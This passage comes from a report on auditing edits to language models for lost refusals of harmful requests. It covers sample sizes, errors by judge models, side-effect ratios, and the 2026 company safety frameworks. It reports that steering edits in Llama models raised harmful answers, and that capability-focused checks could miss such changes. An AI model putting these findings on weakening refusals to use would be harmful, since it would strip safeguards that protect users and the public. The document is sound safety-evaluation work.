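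The harmful requests must be new to everyone who designed the edit, and some should involve kinds of harm that nobody used to find or protect a direction. Frank trained classifiers on five political topics and tested them on a sixth. DeepSeek's classifier averaged 93.8% accuracy, but it fell to 75% when the omitted topic was Xinjiang. Leaving privacy violations or fraud out of the training data would test a harm detector in the same way.

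Both versions of the model should receive identical prompts, including the template around the user's words, and use the same rules for choosing each token. Small differences in format can change the results substantially. Ding and colleagues found that relabelling answers from A and B to 1 and 2 lowered the success of one steering method in Llama 2 7B from 0.83 to 0.68.

If the audit compares directions, it needs enough examples to estimate them. In one model, Frank found a cosine of 0.83 between the political and safety directions with 8 pairs of prompts, but only 0.06 with 120 pairs. He recommends at least 60 to 90 pairs. Even with more examples, the result can depend on which prompts are used. In another model, the cosine was 0.93 with one set of political prompts and 0.16 with a broader set.

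Finally, the developer should write down the largest acceptable loss before seeing any results. There is no standard figure. Ding and colleagues set their thresholds from results on separate development data, which at least prevented them from adjusting the limits to suit the final scores.

### How many prompts the audit needs

Suppose the original model refuses 90% of harmful requests and the developer wants to detect a fall to 85%. The usual standard is a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of that size. If each version of the model answers a different set of prompts, the number needed for each version is

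n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is 0.90, p₂ is 0.85, and p̄ is their average, 0.875. The answer is about 685 prompts per version.

Giving both versions the same prompts is much more efficient, because it removes the variation between easy and hard requests. Only prompts whose outcome changes then matter. If a share b of the prompts lose their refusal and a share c gain one, the number needed is

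n = [1.96√(b + c) + 0.84√(b + c − (b − c)²)]² / (b − c)²

If 6% of prompts lose refusal and 1% gain it, the audit needs about 217 prompts. If 10% lose it and 5% gain it, the net fall is still 5 points, but the audit needs about 469 prompts. Large changes in both directions are realistic, as one of Reblitz-Richardson's tests on OLMo-3 showed. The audit should report losses and gains separately, because each lost refusal is a harmful request that the model now answers, even if gains elsewhere offset it in the net figure.

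With 100 prompts, if 1% of them gained a refusal, the paired test could reliably detect only a fall of about 9 points or more. Smaller samples can be badly misleading. Frank first compared refusals of Chinese and Western political questions using 8 prompts of each kind, and found a gap of 88 points for the model Kimi K2. With 32 prompts, the gap was 9 points. For Baidu's ERNIE, the gap went from −50 to +74 points.

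A change in refusals that is not statistically significant doesn't establish that the edit is safe. Suppose the edited model stops refusing 10 of 400 prompts and starts refusing 4 others. The refusal rate falls by 1.5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from a 0.3-point rise to a 3.3-point fall. If the developer had set 2 points as the largest acceptable fall, the edit would not pass, because the interval includes larger falls.

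If a model answers none of 100 harmful requests, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of prompts, so ruling out a failure rate of 1% takes about 300 prompts without a failure, and 0.1% takes about 3,000.

These numbers apply to each kind of harm the developer wants to assess separately. If 217 prompts are split evenly across seven categories, each has only 31, and a category with no failures could still have a true failure rate of 9%. The prompts must also be independent, because ten rewordings of one request provide much less evidence than ten different requests.

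### Errors by the judge

An audit of this size usually uses another language model to classify the replies, and the classifier's mistakes can hide a loss of refusals. Aziz and colleagues checked 600 labels from their judge, GPT-4o mini, against human labels.

| | Judge: refusal | Judge: not a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Human: refusal | 114 | 13 |
| Human: not a refusal | 32 | 441 |

The judge agreed with people 92.5% of the time, which sounds reassuring. But it recognised only 90% of the real refusals and counted 7% of the other replies as refusals. If the true refusal rate is p, the judge would report about

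0.898p + 0.068(1 − p)

A true fall from 90% to 85% would then look like a fall from 81.5% to 77.3%. An auditor using separate sets of prompts would need about 1,490 prompts per version, instead of 685, to detect this smaller difference.

This calculation assumes the judge makes the same errors with both versions of the model, which may be too optimistic. The human labellers counted a reply as a refusal only if it provided none of the substance requested, whatever warnings it contained. An edited model might give more replies that open with a warning and then help, and a judge could easily mistake these for refusals. If the judge counted 20% of the edited model's non-refusals as refusals, the apparent fall would shrink from 4.2 points to 2.2.

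The error rate may also be higher than 7% for harmful requests, because half of the checked replies were to harmless ones, where most answers are easy to recognise. Errors can be large in difficult cases. In Frank's comparison, the AI model Gemini labelled 43 of 96 replies as politically evasive, and a human rater agreed with only 14 of those labels.

Human raters should label a random sample of replies from the original and edited models without knowing which model wrote each one. They should also check every reply whose label changed after the edit, because these replies determine the result of a paired test. In a test with 217 prompts, there might be only about 15 of them.

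### Side effects per unit of gain

Edits differ in how much they achieve as well as in how much they damage, so comparing their damage alone can be unfair. Chen and Shen (2026), in *Value Alignment Tax*, divide each side effect by the intended gain:

side-effect ratio = average change in another value / |gain in the target value|

Researchers asked models to judge actions in everyday scenarios before and after an intervention meant to strengthen or weaken one value, such as security or power. They also measured how strongly changes in different values occurred together across the scenarios, which the average change in each value can miss. For example, an intervention might make a model less traditional in half the scenarios and more traditional by the same amount in the other half, so the average change would be zero.

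Two stages of training a Qwen3 model to place less value on power produced similar gains (0.120 and 0.109) but different amounts of this coupling (0.126 and 0.158). The stage with the larger gain had less coupling. This difference is only suggestive, because coupling scores in the paper's prompting experiments had standard deviations of 0.01 to 0.02. The measure also treats any linked change as a drawback, even if the other value improves.

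In the published correlations, the moral edit lowered agreement with people on morality by .24 and raised agreement with real prices by .25 or .35, depending on which starting figure is right. If both changes occurred at the same layer, the model lost roughly 0.7 to 1 unit of moral agreement for each unit of price accuracy it gained.

The ratio is also useful for comparing edits that weakened refusal. JSON steering in Llama 2 7B raised harmful answers by 11.5 points and valid JSON by 13 points, a ratio of about 0.9. Compliance steering in Llama 3 8B raised harmful answers by 36.5 points while removing the last 2 points of false refusals, a ratio of about 18.

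An audit should not rely on a ratio alone. The ratio becomes unstable when the gain is small, and some gains in *Value Alignment Tax* were as low as 0.02. A very effective edit could have a low ratio and still remove many refusals, so the developer also needs an absolute limit on lost refusals. Chen and Shen do not propose an acceptable level.

### What developers' safety frameworks require

The large AI companies' 2026 safety frameworks do not require an audit like this after every edit, because they focus on catastrophic risks. OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to explain how its practices meet new rules in California and the European Union. The risks it covers include a model contributing materially to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident.

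For models covered by the EU's AI Act, OpenAI will update its safety report if it has reason to believe that the basis for accepting a model's risks no longer holds, for example because further training has materially changed the model's capabilities. Every six months, it will also decide whether its most capable models need an updated report. It "may" run lighter tests when it releases an updated model or suspects that a model's risks have changed. The framework does not specify a test of refusals.

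Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, version effective from July) requires a risk report every three to six months. Anthropic must also publish an extra analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, or when it finds that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. A small edit that made a model refuse less often would not clearly meet either condition.

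If a report describes a safeguard, Anthropic has committed to either keep to that description or track and report noteworthy changes. It should also try to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly increase risk. An edit that weakened refusals of requests about biological weapons could fall under this commitment if the report relied on those refusals. Anthropic's plans for guarding against such weapons also include separate classifiers, which an edit to the model's activations would leave in place.

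Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* addresses severe risks from powerful capabilities, and the company uses its protocols to look for those capabilities throughout a model's life, according to its *Frontier Safety* page. Removing a moral direction could make a model more willing to help with fraud or harassment without giving it any new capability, so a search for dangerous capabilities could miss the change.

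These frameworks also cover only the companies' own models. Anyone can download Qwen2.5 7B, edit it to rate grammar more fairly, and decide for themselves whether to test the edited version for safety.
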